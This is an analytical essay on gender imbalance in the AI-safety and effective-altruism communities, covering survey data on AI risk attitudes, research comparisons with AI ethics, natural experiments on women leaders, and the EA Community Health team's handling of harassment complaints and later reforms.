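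The same reasoning doesn't hold for AI safety. The communities that worry most about an AI catastrophe are mostly male, even though women see more risk in AI than men do. According to Pew Research Center, 68 percent of American women and 58 percent of American men think AI is advancing too quickly. More than 60 percent of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey took a stronger position, supporting a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development.

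The little evidence available does not support the idea that men worry more about catastrophe from AI and women more about everyday harms. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared men and women on nine kinds of anxiety and found that women were more afraid of a revolt by machines, scoring 3.10 on average against men's 2.95, while men were more anxious about losing their jobs to AI. Both differences are small and only just statistically significant.

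A better explanation is that very few people act on this fear. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. A group that small could be mostly male even if most people who share its fear are women.

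This minority may stand apart partly because its members know more about AI, or think they do. In a 2024 YouGov poll described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 55 percent of men and 41 percent of women said they had heard a lot about AI. The websites that introduce people to the argument for AI catastrophe also have mostly male readers.

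Worry may also keep women away from AI while leaving men willing to work on it. In the British data that Stephany and Duszynski analysed, the biggest gender gaps in use, over 45 percentage points, were among younger, digitally skilled people who were very concerned about AI's effects on society. An AI-safety programme would hope to recruit people like these. The data cover chatbot use, not career choice, but a woman who avoids a technology because she distrusts it probably won't want a career in it. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* also found that women reported more anxiety about AI than men and used it less.

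Attitudes to risk could explain why men are less worried about AI on average but more likely to join the small group that tries to stop it from killing everyone. A person who dislikes gambling will tend to be wary of AI, but may also be reluctant to devote a career to a small chance of preventing a disaster. Distributing bednets is more like taking the certain $1,000. In the 2022 EA Survey, men were more willing than others to be roughly neutral about risk even if that made them more likely to have no impact, and more comfortable with projects that would probably fail but could do enormous good.

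AE Studio's results cast some doubt on this. Fewer than 15 percent of its alignment researchers had a strong taste for risk, and on average they leaned slightly towards caution. But its questions measured risk-taking as a general trait, and people who are careful about their own safety can still be willing to spend years on research that will probably fail.

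## Do fields with more women work on different questions?

A field's papers show what its researchers work on, which may differ from the priorities they report in surveys. AI ethics is the closest field to AI safety: it also tries to prevent harm from AI, and it has more women. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as hiring software that marks down women's applications. Gebru and several other critics of AI safety come from this field.

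### What the two fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 on. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference, so they took the safety papers from an earlier review, from 35 laboratories and from some individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three types of risk.

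The ethics papers most often dealt with discrimination, exclusion and toxic language, and especially with bias in automated decisions. The safety papers most often dealt with design mistakes, such as a poorly chosen model or a misleading test. Some topics appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers wrote about employers who manage workers by algorithm and people who can't appeal an automated decision, while safety researchers wrote about AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other.

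AI ethics and AI safety overlap more than a simple division between present problems and extinction suggests. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak regulation, and many safety papers concern ordinary engineering faults. Some ethics papers don't discuss who gets hurt. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) classed about half of the AIES papers from 2018 to 2021 as "agnostic" about disparities between groups, compared with a quarter of those from FAccT.

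Specialists don't always choose between the two sets of worries either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts, 26 percent of them women, rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for five of the risks. These included dangerous AI capabilities and weapons, as well as environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

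### The share of women in each field

Acuna and Liang, in *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, used software to guess authors' gender from their names. They estimated that men were 67.6 percent of authors at FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2020, and 78.8 percent at ten leading computer science conferences.

Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, made a similar comparison within one field, natural language processing, which includes the study of chatbots. He looked up the 50 most relevant authors for each of 15 search terms and recorded their gender from the pronouns in their profiles and in articles about them. Women were 34 percent of the authors for "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and 18 percent for the other twelve terms.

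The best figures for AI safety come from AE Studio's survey and MATS's applications. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers in general and provides a useful baseline.

| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey | about 10% |
| AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 10% |
| Leading language researchers, other topics | 18% |
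| Authors at ten computer science conferences, 2018–2020 | 21% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 32% |
| Authors at the two ethics conferences, 2018–2020 | 32% |
| Leading language researchers, fairness and related topics | 34% |

These figures come from different years and methods, so small gaps mean little. But alignment researchers seem to be about as male as other AI researchers, which makes ethics the unusual field. MATS's latest applicants include the same share of women as the ethics authors did, yet they are applying to work on quite different problems, so the share of women in a field doesn't determine what it studies.

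### Who got a hearing

In 2023 several journalists argued that the public had ignored women who warned about AI's present harms and then listened to men who warned of extinction. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), the fullest version of this argument, describes how Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested facial-analysis software and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 percent for white men. Gebru later co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models while working at Google. Google asked the co-authors it employed to take their names off the paper, and Gebru lost her job in the dispute that followed in late 2020. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned.

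In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI on the front page of The New York Times. Later that month he and more than 350 other executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that such people worry about extinction because they are rich, white or "male enough to get out of" structural inequality. Her explanation may fit the signatories, but in the general population women fear AI at least as much as men do.

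Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out when Gebru was forced from the company. Hinton replied in Rolling Stone India that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case. He had already told CNN that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. He added that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent attention, but that he considers being replaced by machines a worse threat. His comparison of how bad each outcome would be doesn't explain why newspapers cover one person more than another.

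Men dominate news coverage of AI. In a 2023 Guardian article reproduced by Simon Fraser University, Luba Kassova reports that English-language news about AI quoted men 3.7 times as often as women that year. Articles on AI mentioned Sam Altman twice as often as all 42 women on Time's list of the 100 most influential people in AI combined. The Conversation criticised a New York Times list of the people behind modern AI for naming no women.

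A ratio of 3.7 to 1 means women received about 21 percent of the quotations. Women were also about 21 percent of the authors at the ten computer science conferences, so journalists may have quoted them roughly in proportion to their numbers. The ratio also covers everyone quoted about AI, including executives announcing products, so it doesn't compare women who warned about bias with men who warned about extinction. Altman is also a poor comparison because he runs the company that makes ChatGPT.

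*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) ranked Gebru's departure from Google among the five most-covered news topics in AI ethics in 2020. Buolamwini discussed facial recognition with President Biden at a private meeting in 2023. But readers may learn very little about a researcher's work from a story about her losing her job, so Gebru's warnings could have been neglected despite the heavy coverage.

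Timing could explain much of the difference. Few people had used a large language model in 2020, and hundreds of millions had heard of ChatGPT by the time Hinton spoke. Yudkowsky had warned of extinction for years before 2023 without making the front page. A fair test would compare men and women of similar standing who gave the same warning in the same month, and nobody quoted in these articles had made that comparison.

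### Why the comparison can't isolate gender

AI ethics and AI safety differ in many ways besides their share of women. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science rather than the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Someone trained to ask who benefits from a technology will tend to find different problems from someone trained to ask how an algorithm could fail. The questions researchers ask also depend on what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that most didn't know basic safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like power.

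The fields also differ in funding and politics. AI safety relies heavily on money from Coefficient Giving, whereas Google had more authors at the ethics conferences than any other institution. About 55 percent of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey called themselves progressive, and the share is probably higher in ethics, because critical theory tends to attract people on the left. At the ethics conferences, 74 percent of authors worked in the United States, compared with 42 percent at the computer science conferences, and a larger proportion were white. Any of these differences could affect which harms researchers notice.

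AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely collaborate, which keeps such differences going. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of the papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. Ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people who are suffering now, while safety researchers complain that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on.

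Tint's comparison avoids some of these problems, since everyone in it studies language and computers. But it can't show whether women got the field to study fairness or took up fairness because the field already studied it. Tint suggests that women might gather in fairness research because people affected by bias may want to study it, the atmosphere may be friendlier, and students may follow role models of their own sex. Women may also have left other topics because of how colleagues treated them.

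Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers have become more like ethics papers, and the share of women among applicants to MATS has recently risen. These trends don't settle whether having more women changes the questions a field studies, because AI products also came into wide use in those years and gave safety researchers more present harms to study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

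### Village councils led by women

The ideal way to isolate the effect of gender would be to put women in charge of some groups at random, and India did almost exactly this. A 1992 constitutional amendment required states to reserve a third of village council headships for women. Officials listed the councils by an old serial number and reserved every third one, so the reserved councils should not have differed from the others beforehand. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared what 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan built. Women headed only 6.5 percent of the unreserved councils in the West Bengal sample and 1.7 percent in Rajasthan.

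Chattopadhyay and Duflo recorded the complaints and requests that men and women brought to the councils. Women in both states complained about drinking water more often than men did, and the reserved councils invested more in it. In West Bengal, villages under reserved councils had about 24 new or repaired drinking-water facilities on average, compared with about 15 under other councils. Women complained about roads more than men did in West Bengal, where reserved councils spent more on them, and less than men did in Rajasthan, where reserved councils spent less. The women leaders were evidently responding to local circumstances, and no general theory of feminine values would have predicted both results.

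The women leaders made choices that suited women because they wanted the same things themselves. Their inexperience, poorer backgrounds and lower chances of re-election didn't explain the results. According to J-PAL, a research centre that Duflo co-founded, women leaders weren't more responsive to women's complaints either.

Later research has been less consistent. Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao (2008) studied councils in four southern Indian states and found that women leaders generally performed no differently from men. The women did better where they had more political experience and where upper castes owned less of the land. A woman leader may therefore change little if other people still hold the power.

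Chattopadhyay and Duflo include this possibility in a simple model:

policy = *α* × leader's preference + (1 − *α*) × local elite's preference

Here *α* is the leader's share of the influence over policy, from 0 to 1. If a woman replaces a man and their preferences differ by *d*, the policy changes by *α* × *d*. The same reasoning might apply to work on the far future. Future people can't vote or complain to the leader now, so the head of a rich foundation may have an *α* close to 1. The leader's identity would then matter more than it does in a village.

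But *d* is probably smaller. A village woman who fetches water every day knows something about pumps that her husband may not, whereas neither sex has any experience of living in space. Suppose *α* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5 in a village, and *α* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1 in a foundation. The policy would change by 0.20 in the village and by only 0.09 in the foundation, even though the foundation's leader has far more freedom.

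Selection could reduce *d* further. The reservation rule brought in women who would rarely have become leaders otherwise, whereas women who rise through AI safety have usually impressed the same funders and mentors as the men.

### Patents for women's health

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, used software to analyse the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35 percent more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference persisted across decades and areas of research. The researchers estimated that there would have been thousands more inventions for women without the shortage of women inventors.

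The 35 percent increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 patents by men focused on women's health, 13 or 14 in every 100 by women would. Most women inventors would still be working on something else. Inventors also weren't assigned at random, so women who already cared about women's health may have been more likely to become inventors. But Mathias Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, when they examined about 1.5 million medical papers. Papers with women among their authors were more likely to consider sex or gender in the analysis.

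Some AI-safety work resembles biomedical invention. A team deciding which misuses of an image generator to test for might think of bioweapon diagrams and forget about fake nude pictures of classmates. A woman who has received such pictures could well raise the subject, and the way people used the generator would soon show whether she was right to. An equivalent is much harder to identify for a paper on how many digital minds a galaxy could support. The patent study gives good reason to expect overlooked topics where a technology already affects men and women differently, but much less reason where no one has yet lived with the technology.

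### Different topics or better answers

The council and patent studies measure which topics people choose, not whether women's work is better or their beliefs are more often true. In an earlier version of their study, covering 165 councils, Chattopadhyay and Duflo found that male leaders invested more in education, so a village led by a woman might get a well instead of a classroom, which is an improvement only if the village needs the well more. Adding topics wouldn't make a field's existing papers more accurate, but it can improve the field, because a paper on a neglected subject may be worth more than the hundredth paper on a popular one.

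Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, come closer to measuring quality. They analysed 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000 and found that mixed teams produced more novel and more highly cited work than all-male or all-female teams of the same size. More evenly balanced teams did better still. A paper counted as novel if it cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together. The advantage remained after they controlled for differences between individual researchers, so it isn't only due to the best scientists preferring mixed teams.

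Differences between projects could still explain the result. A scientist planning an ambitious study may recruit more widely and end up with a mixed team, but work with two old friends on a routine study. The ambitious study would then attract more citations whatever the gender of the team. The result also gives little support to the idea that women have a better way of thinking, since all-female teams would gain from adding men. It fits better with Longino's view that people with different assumptions catch each other's mistakes.

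Tint concludes from such research that diversity "demonstrably improves research quality", which goes too far if quality means truth. An unusual set of references can support a false conclusion, and scientists often cite papers to disagree with them. False medical claims tend to fail when doctors try the treatment, but claims about the far future can be cited for decades without facing such a test. A mixed team's papers on the far future might therefore be more original and more often cited without being more accurate.

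Researchers could partly avoid this problem by randomly assigning forecasters to all-male, all-female and mixed teams, asking them about AI developments over the coming year, and scoring their answers. Random assignment would prevent better forecasters from choosing mixed teams. But people who are good at predicting next year's AI systems may not be good at predicting what civilisation will be like in a thousand years, and researchers can't use forecasts to determine which future people ought to want.

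## Reforms and what followed them

Nobody has run an experiment like that in these communities, but their organisations have changed how they handle complaints and have tried to bring in more women. Most of the documented changes are in effective altruism, where Julia Wise has handled complaints for CEA since 2016.

### What the Community Health team can do

Someone with a complaint about another effective altruist can go to a local organiser, an employer or CEA's Community Health team. In *Contact people for the EA community*, Wise, Low and Darnell introduce themselves as the team's community liaisons. People can write to the team anonymously or arrange a live text chat from an anonymous email address.

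According to Wise's August 2022 account, the team may do nothing, talk to the person about their behaviour, bar them from CEA's events, tell other EA groups about the problem or, very rarely, warn the public. It also advises local organisers, who make their own decisions, and CEA sometimes pays for a mediator or lawyer. Wise later added a note to the forum version of the account, *The community health team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022), saying that some of it is out of date, so it mainly shows how things worked before the scandals of 2023.

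The team can't make anyone answer its questions, and it can't expel people from a movement that has no membership list. A man it bars from EA Global can still go to a pub meetup or rent a room in a group house. Future Perfect reports that the team tries to reach such places through workshops and materials for local organisers.

Few of the 20 cases that Wise lists for roughly 2021 led to exclusion. She told one person to stay away from CEA conferences and another to stay away from the next one and possibly later ones. She and other moderators removed a third person from a Facebook group. In three cases she took no action, usually because she had looked into the accusation and concluded that the behaviour wasn't abusive.

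### Complaints that the accused can't answer

If the person complaining agrees, Wise asks the accused for their side. She found that the two usually agree on the basic facts but often disagree about what those facts mean. Some cases end with an apology.

Complaints are much harder to handle when the person making them doesn't want the accused to know. Wise illustrates this with "Steve", a composite of several real people. His former partner says he intimidated her during an argument, and people where he used to live describe him as pushy. One says he pressed to keep staying at their home after they no longer wanted him there. None of them wants Steve to know who complained. When he applies for EA Global, Wise rejects him and tells him she can't explain the details.

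Some universities break confidentiality in such cases for the good of the community. Wise refuses to, because she thinks people would stop coming to her if she did. She usually compromises by keeping the accused person out of CEA's events, sometimes telling their local organiser what kind of concern she has heard, and advising against giving them roles such as community organising. She usually doesn't object to their doing research or writing. She admits this is unfair to anyone whose accusers are wrong.

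One critic on the EA Forum replied that everyone in a dispute fears retaliation, including people who make false accusations, so the team should hardly ever act on a complaint that the accused can't see. That would be a good rule for a criminal court, but a conference organiser makes much smaller decisions, and several people who don't know each other are unlikely to invent similar stories. The critic's point is stronger when there is only one accuser, or when private advice leads to someone losing a job. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the team is too harsh or too lenient.

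Wise also tries to balance the shortage of talented people against the risk of a culture where they "can predictably get away with bad stuff if they're also producing impact". In February 2023 she clarified that her remark about giving people a second or third chance referred to people who make inappropriate comments and get feedback, not people who commit assault.

Harsher penalties could reduce reporting too. After Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK, one woman wrote on the forum that she would now be afraid to report misconduct. She wanted to be safe without destroying anyone's life, and she thought the team might overreact to avoid another public backlash.

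### The investigation of a trustee

*Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, the TIME investigation (Alter, 2023), didn't name Cotton-Barratt, but Wise identified him to the boards of EV UK and its American sister charity, EV US. He left the EV UK board on 11 February 2023. The two charities then hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate his conduct and the Community Health team's response. The investigators spoke to Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager Nicole Ross and several women, and read messages from the time.

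In January 2024 the EV US Board and EV UK Board published their conclusions:

- Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, several of whom were upset by it.
- He had not consistently acknowledged the resulting conflicts of interest.
- In at least one case, he kept making unwanted attempts at contact after being asked to stop.
- Some of the incidents happened after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate.

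The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from the charities' jobs, events and shared offices for two years from his resignation. He had to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning to any of their activities, and would also need the boards' permission to attend overnight events. He accepted the restrictions and called the overall impression "broadly accurate", although the finding about continued contact confused him.

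Some forum users thought two years was a long ban for what they saw as clumsiness. Another replied that strangers praising his character would hardly encourage a woman who had put up with his advances to speak. Outsiders can't settle whether the ban was too long, because the boards withheld most of the evidence to protect the women's anonymity. The boards advised readers to change their minds less than they would have with fuller information.

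The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important mistakes. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and no procedure required her to hand the case to a colleague. There was no policy on when she should alert the boards, and few people could check her decisions. The team had also done too little to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards considered firing or suspending staff but decided that the mistakes, which they believed were unintentional, didn't justify it.

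A rule against handling friends' cases would still have left the complaints officer in a difficult position, because Cotton-Barratt sat on the board of the charity that housed her employer.

### New procedures and an old structure

The boards ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate cases, and to get the charities' lawyers to approve them. The boards also began consulting the team before appointing new members. *Community Health & Special Projects* describes the team's own 2023 review, for which staff showed anonymised cases to outsiders and consulted an employment lawyer, HR professionals and ombudspeople.

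Wise said the most important change was getting more help from colleagues, particularly in cases about influential people. In one difficult case, two staff members reviewed the information and wrote their proposals separately before comparing them. The team now checks every month whether it follows its new practices. It was also developing a way to get outside opinions on complaints about anyone with power over the team.

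Writing separately matters because a second reader who has already heard a colleague's view may agree with it for that reason alone. If each person has a 30 percent chance of missing a warning sign and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But two people who work in the same office and have the same friends will tend to miss the same things, so adding a second reader would help less.

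*Two things that I think could make the community better* argues that the team should leave CEA because people would trust an independent body more. The team considered this in 2023 and noted that independence might also make it harder to coordinate with others. It hadn't left by March 2026, according to a copy of its web page in Longterm Wiki's *Community Health*.

That page also lists the team's guidance on power dynamics between people in EA. The guidance dates from June 2022, eight months before the TIME article, and Wise based it partly on what the woman in the job-interview case had told her. A guide from February 2024 covers what to check before accepting a job or internship.

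In *Mediation for bullying, sexual harassment and other community problems*, Wise (2021) warned EA groups that people disagree about whether mediation is suitable when one person has much more power than the other. She thought face-to-face mediation was sometimes wrong altogether. Her warning predates the mediation sessions at the San Francisco house, but a private household had no obligation to read or follow it.

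### The next serious case at CEA

Riley wrote his document about Frances Lorenz in November 2024, ten months after the boards published their findings. The Community Health team's new procedures made no difference, because CEA treated the case as an HR matter.

CEA had also revised its anti-harassment policy after mishandling an earlier case. As Lorenz recounts in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, the policy required managers who saw suspected harassment to take appropriate steps or risk discipline. Several recipients of Riley's document were the official contacts for such reports. CEA didn't investigate the managers' inaction after she complained. Its lawyers later told her that an investigation would have delayed a decision, and that they had wanted a quick one for her sake.

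Much more changed after the board's investigator reported. CEA started a process that ended in Riley's resignation, hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a policy on professional and personal interactions. It also reached a settlement with Lorenz that, to her lawyer's surprise, left her free to write about the case. By then she had told the board she meant to go public, and a respected man in the movement had contacted the chief executive on her behalf. She doesn't know which of these made the difference, and outsiders can't tell either.

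Lorenz thinks the new policy doesn't address the problem, since the old one was clear enough about what should have happened. Her case supports that view, although it is only one case. A written duty to act on harassment doesn't help if those responsible don't recognise harassment when they read about it, so an HR manager who has handled investigations elsewhere may help more than another policy. The chief executive partly agreed, writing that it would be naive to expect ordinary HR training to solve everything.

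### Rationalist and AI-safety organisations

The clearest organisational response among rationalists is still CFAR's apology and ban in the 2018 Brent Dill case. Rationalists have no central charity like CEA, so the organisers of each meetup or group house mostly decide whom to exclude. This can work well when the organiser is sensible, but a man barred by one group can easily try another.

AI safety has a similar gap. In 2023 the Community Health team considered moving more of its effort into the field, where it saw many new organisations, a lot of money and many chances to repeat old mistakes. Chana Messinger, the team's interim head at the time, acknowledged that the team would have fewer ways to act there, since it couldn't keep people out of events that CEA didn't run. Commenters worried that one team's mistake would then damage the reputations of both fields. One suggested that AI safety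 needed its own coordinating body.

Some organisations have written their own rules. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, has a *Sexual harassment policy* that lists responses from an informal conversation to a permanent ban. An affected person can bring someone to any conversation about a report. Other organisations seem to have much less. When Lorenz and two colleagues asked for incident reports in October 2026, they said they had heard many firsthand accounts of reporting systems in the wider EA and AI-safety world that didn't work or didn't exist.

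The three women plan to publish recommendations and an open letter. They will also ask funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. Such standards could reach employers that CEA has no authority over, because few AI-safety nonprofits can ignore their main funder. But CEA already had a policy, an HR department and lawyers in 2024, so it would probably have met a standard that required only these. A better standard might require an outside investigator for any complaint that involves senior staff, and let the person complaining see the evidence before anyone decides.

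### Mentoring for women

Other reforms try to change who joins and who stays. Magnify Mentoring began in 2019 as WANBAM. It matches women, non-binary people and trans people with more experienced people in effective altruism and related fields. Athena, which Claire Short launched in 2023, offers mentoring to women who want to do technical alignment research.

Athena's supporters argued that more women would improve the research itself, and critics objected that the studies cited for this had small samples. In a small study, a few unusual teams can produce a large difference by chance, and journals are more likely to publish that result than one showing little or no difference. This objection does not apply to Yang and colleagues' study, which covered millions of medical papers, but medicine is not closely comparable to alignment research, and citation counts are not a close measure of its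 quality.

Athena could be worthwhile whether or not mixed teams write more original papers. If capable women are missing from alignment research because they know nobody in it, helping them enter is worthwhile even if they think exactly as the men do. That case depends on whether mentoring leads women into research careers they wouldn't otherwise have had.

References from AI-safety organisations predict selection at MATS, and mentoring could plausibly help women get them. A newcomer who meets an established researcher through Athena may be able to ask that researcher for one. A scheme for women could also leave participants knowing each other well but not the men who run most of the projects, unless some of those men are mentors.

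### Merit, standards and the mission

Some people in these communities object that selection should depend on ability alone, and that efforts to increase the number of women will lower standards. Whether standards fall depends on the stage at which an organisation intervenes. Advertising a fellowship to more women does not change the admissions test, and if more good people apply for the same number of places, the standard should rise. Reserving places for women could lower the standard if the organisation passed over stronger men to fill them.

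Women met the MATS mentors' standard at almost the same rate as men, so the figures show no sign of lower standards for women. The rates could also have been this close if women were weaker applicants on average and mentors made allowances for them, so a check with names removed would be more convincing. But the increase in women applying does not by itself show that MATS favours them.

The objection is stronger against CEA's choice of conference speakers. CEA considers gender balance when it invites them, so a man might lose a slot. Speaker selection was never a precise measure of merit, though, because organisers also consider topic, fame and availability.

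Women-only schemes also turn away men who may need a mentor as much, such as a self-taught programmer in a small town who knows nobody in the field. Defenders usually reply that men can already find mentors informally in a field run mostly by men, which is probably true of a man at Oxford or Berkeley but less true of the programmer. The equal pass rates at MATS suggest that women aren't at a great disadvantage by the time they apply there. The case for separate mentoring is therefore stronger if women have trouble before applying or after they enter.

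Others say that attention to gender distracts from more urgent work. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone's life within a decade would consider time spent on diversity wasted. But ignoring mistreatment takes up time too. Lorenz's complaint led to two investigations and an appeal, and as a result CEA lost both her and Sarah Gokhale, who took their experience elsewhere. This is a strong argument for dealing with complaints properly the first time. It is a weaker argument for recruitment schemes, which have to compete with other ways of finding good researchers. A funder could fairly ask how many women enter the field per dollar spent, and how many would have done so anyway.

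### What the numbers show since 2022

Women's share of EA Survey respondents fell from 29.3 percent in 2022 to 26.3 percent in 2024, although one might expect more women in the movement if EA's reforms were working well. Men remained slightly more satisfied with the community than everyone else.

The whole fall in women's share of respondents comes from a difference of only about 80 women. If the number of women responding had dropped by the same proportion as the number of men, about 583 women would have answered in 2024; the actual number was about 504. A link to the survey in one popular newsletter for women might have made up the difference.

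The share of women applying to MATS went the other way. But the applicants who met the mentors' standard did not become steadily less male, as the cohort figures imply:

| Cohort | Women among applicants | Women who passed | Men who passed | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% | 14 | 31 | 31% |
| 8 | 28% | 12 | 42 | 22% |
| 9 | 30% | 21 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 32% | 30 | 76 | 28% |

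The number of women who passed roughly doubled between the first of these cohorts and the last, but their share shows no clear trend because the number of men who passed grew even faster. Each cohort has so few women that three or four more passes would noticeably change the percentages, so it is too early to say that the field's intake of researchers is becoming more balanced.

These trends don't isolate the effect of any reform, because too much else happened at the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and the TIME article followed three months later. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* describes the charities' wider reforms as an effort to recover from FTX's collapse, so not all the organisational changes were about the treatment of women. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building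 sustainable momentum* says engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025.

Women's share might have fallen further without the reforms, or the reforms might have had no effect. Publicity about misconduct could also have driven women away even while the handling of complaints improved. MATS applicants, by contrast, became less male, but interest in AI grew enormously over the same period, so the program might have attracted more women without trying.

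Complaint totals are no easier to interpret, because a better complaints team should reduce misconduct but also bring in more reports of it.

Mentoring would be the easiest reform to test. When a scheme has more suitable applicants than mentors, it could assign the places by lottery and compare how many applicants with and without a mentor work in the field three years later. The two groups would then differ at the start only by chance. If half of the women without a mentor were still in the field, the scheme would need about 90 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 70 percent among those with one. Detecting a rise to 60 percent would take nearly 400 in each group, so small schemes would have to pool their results.
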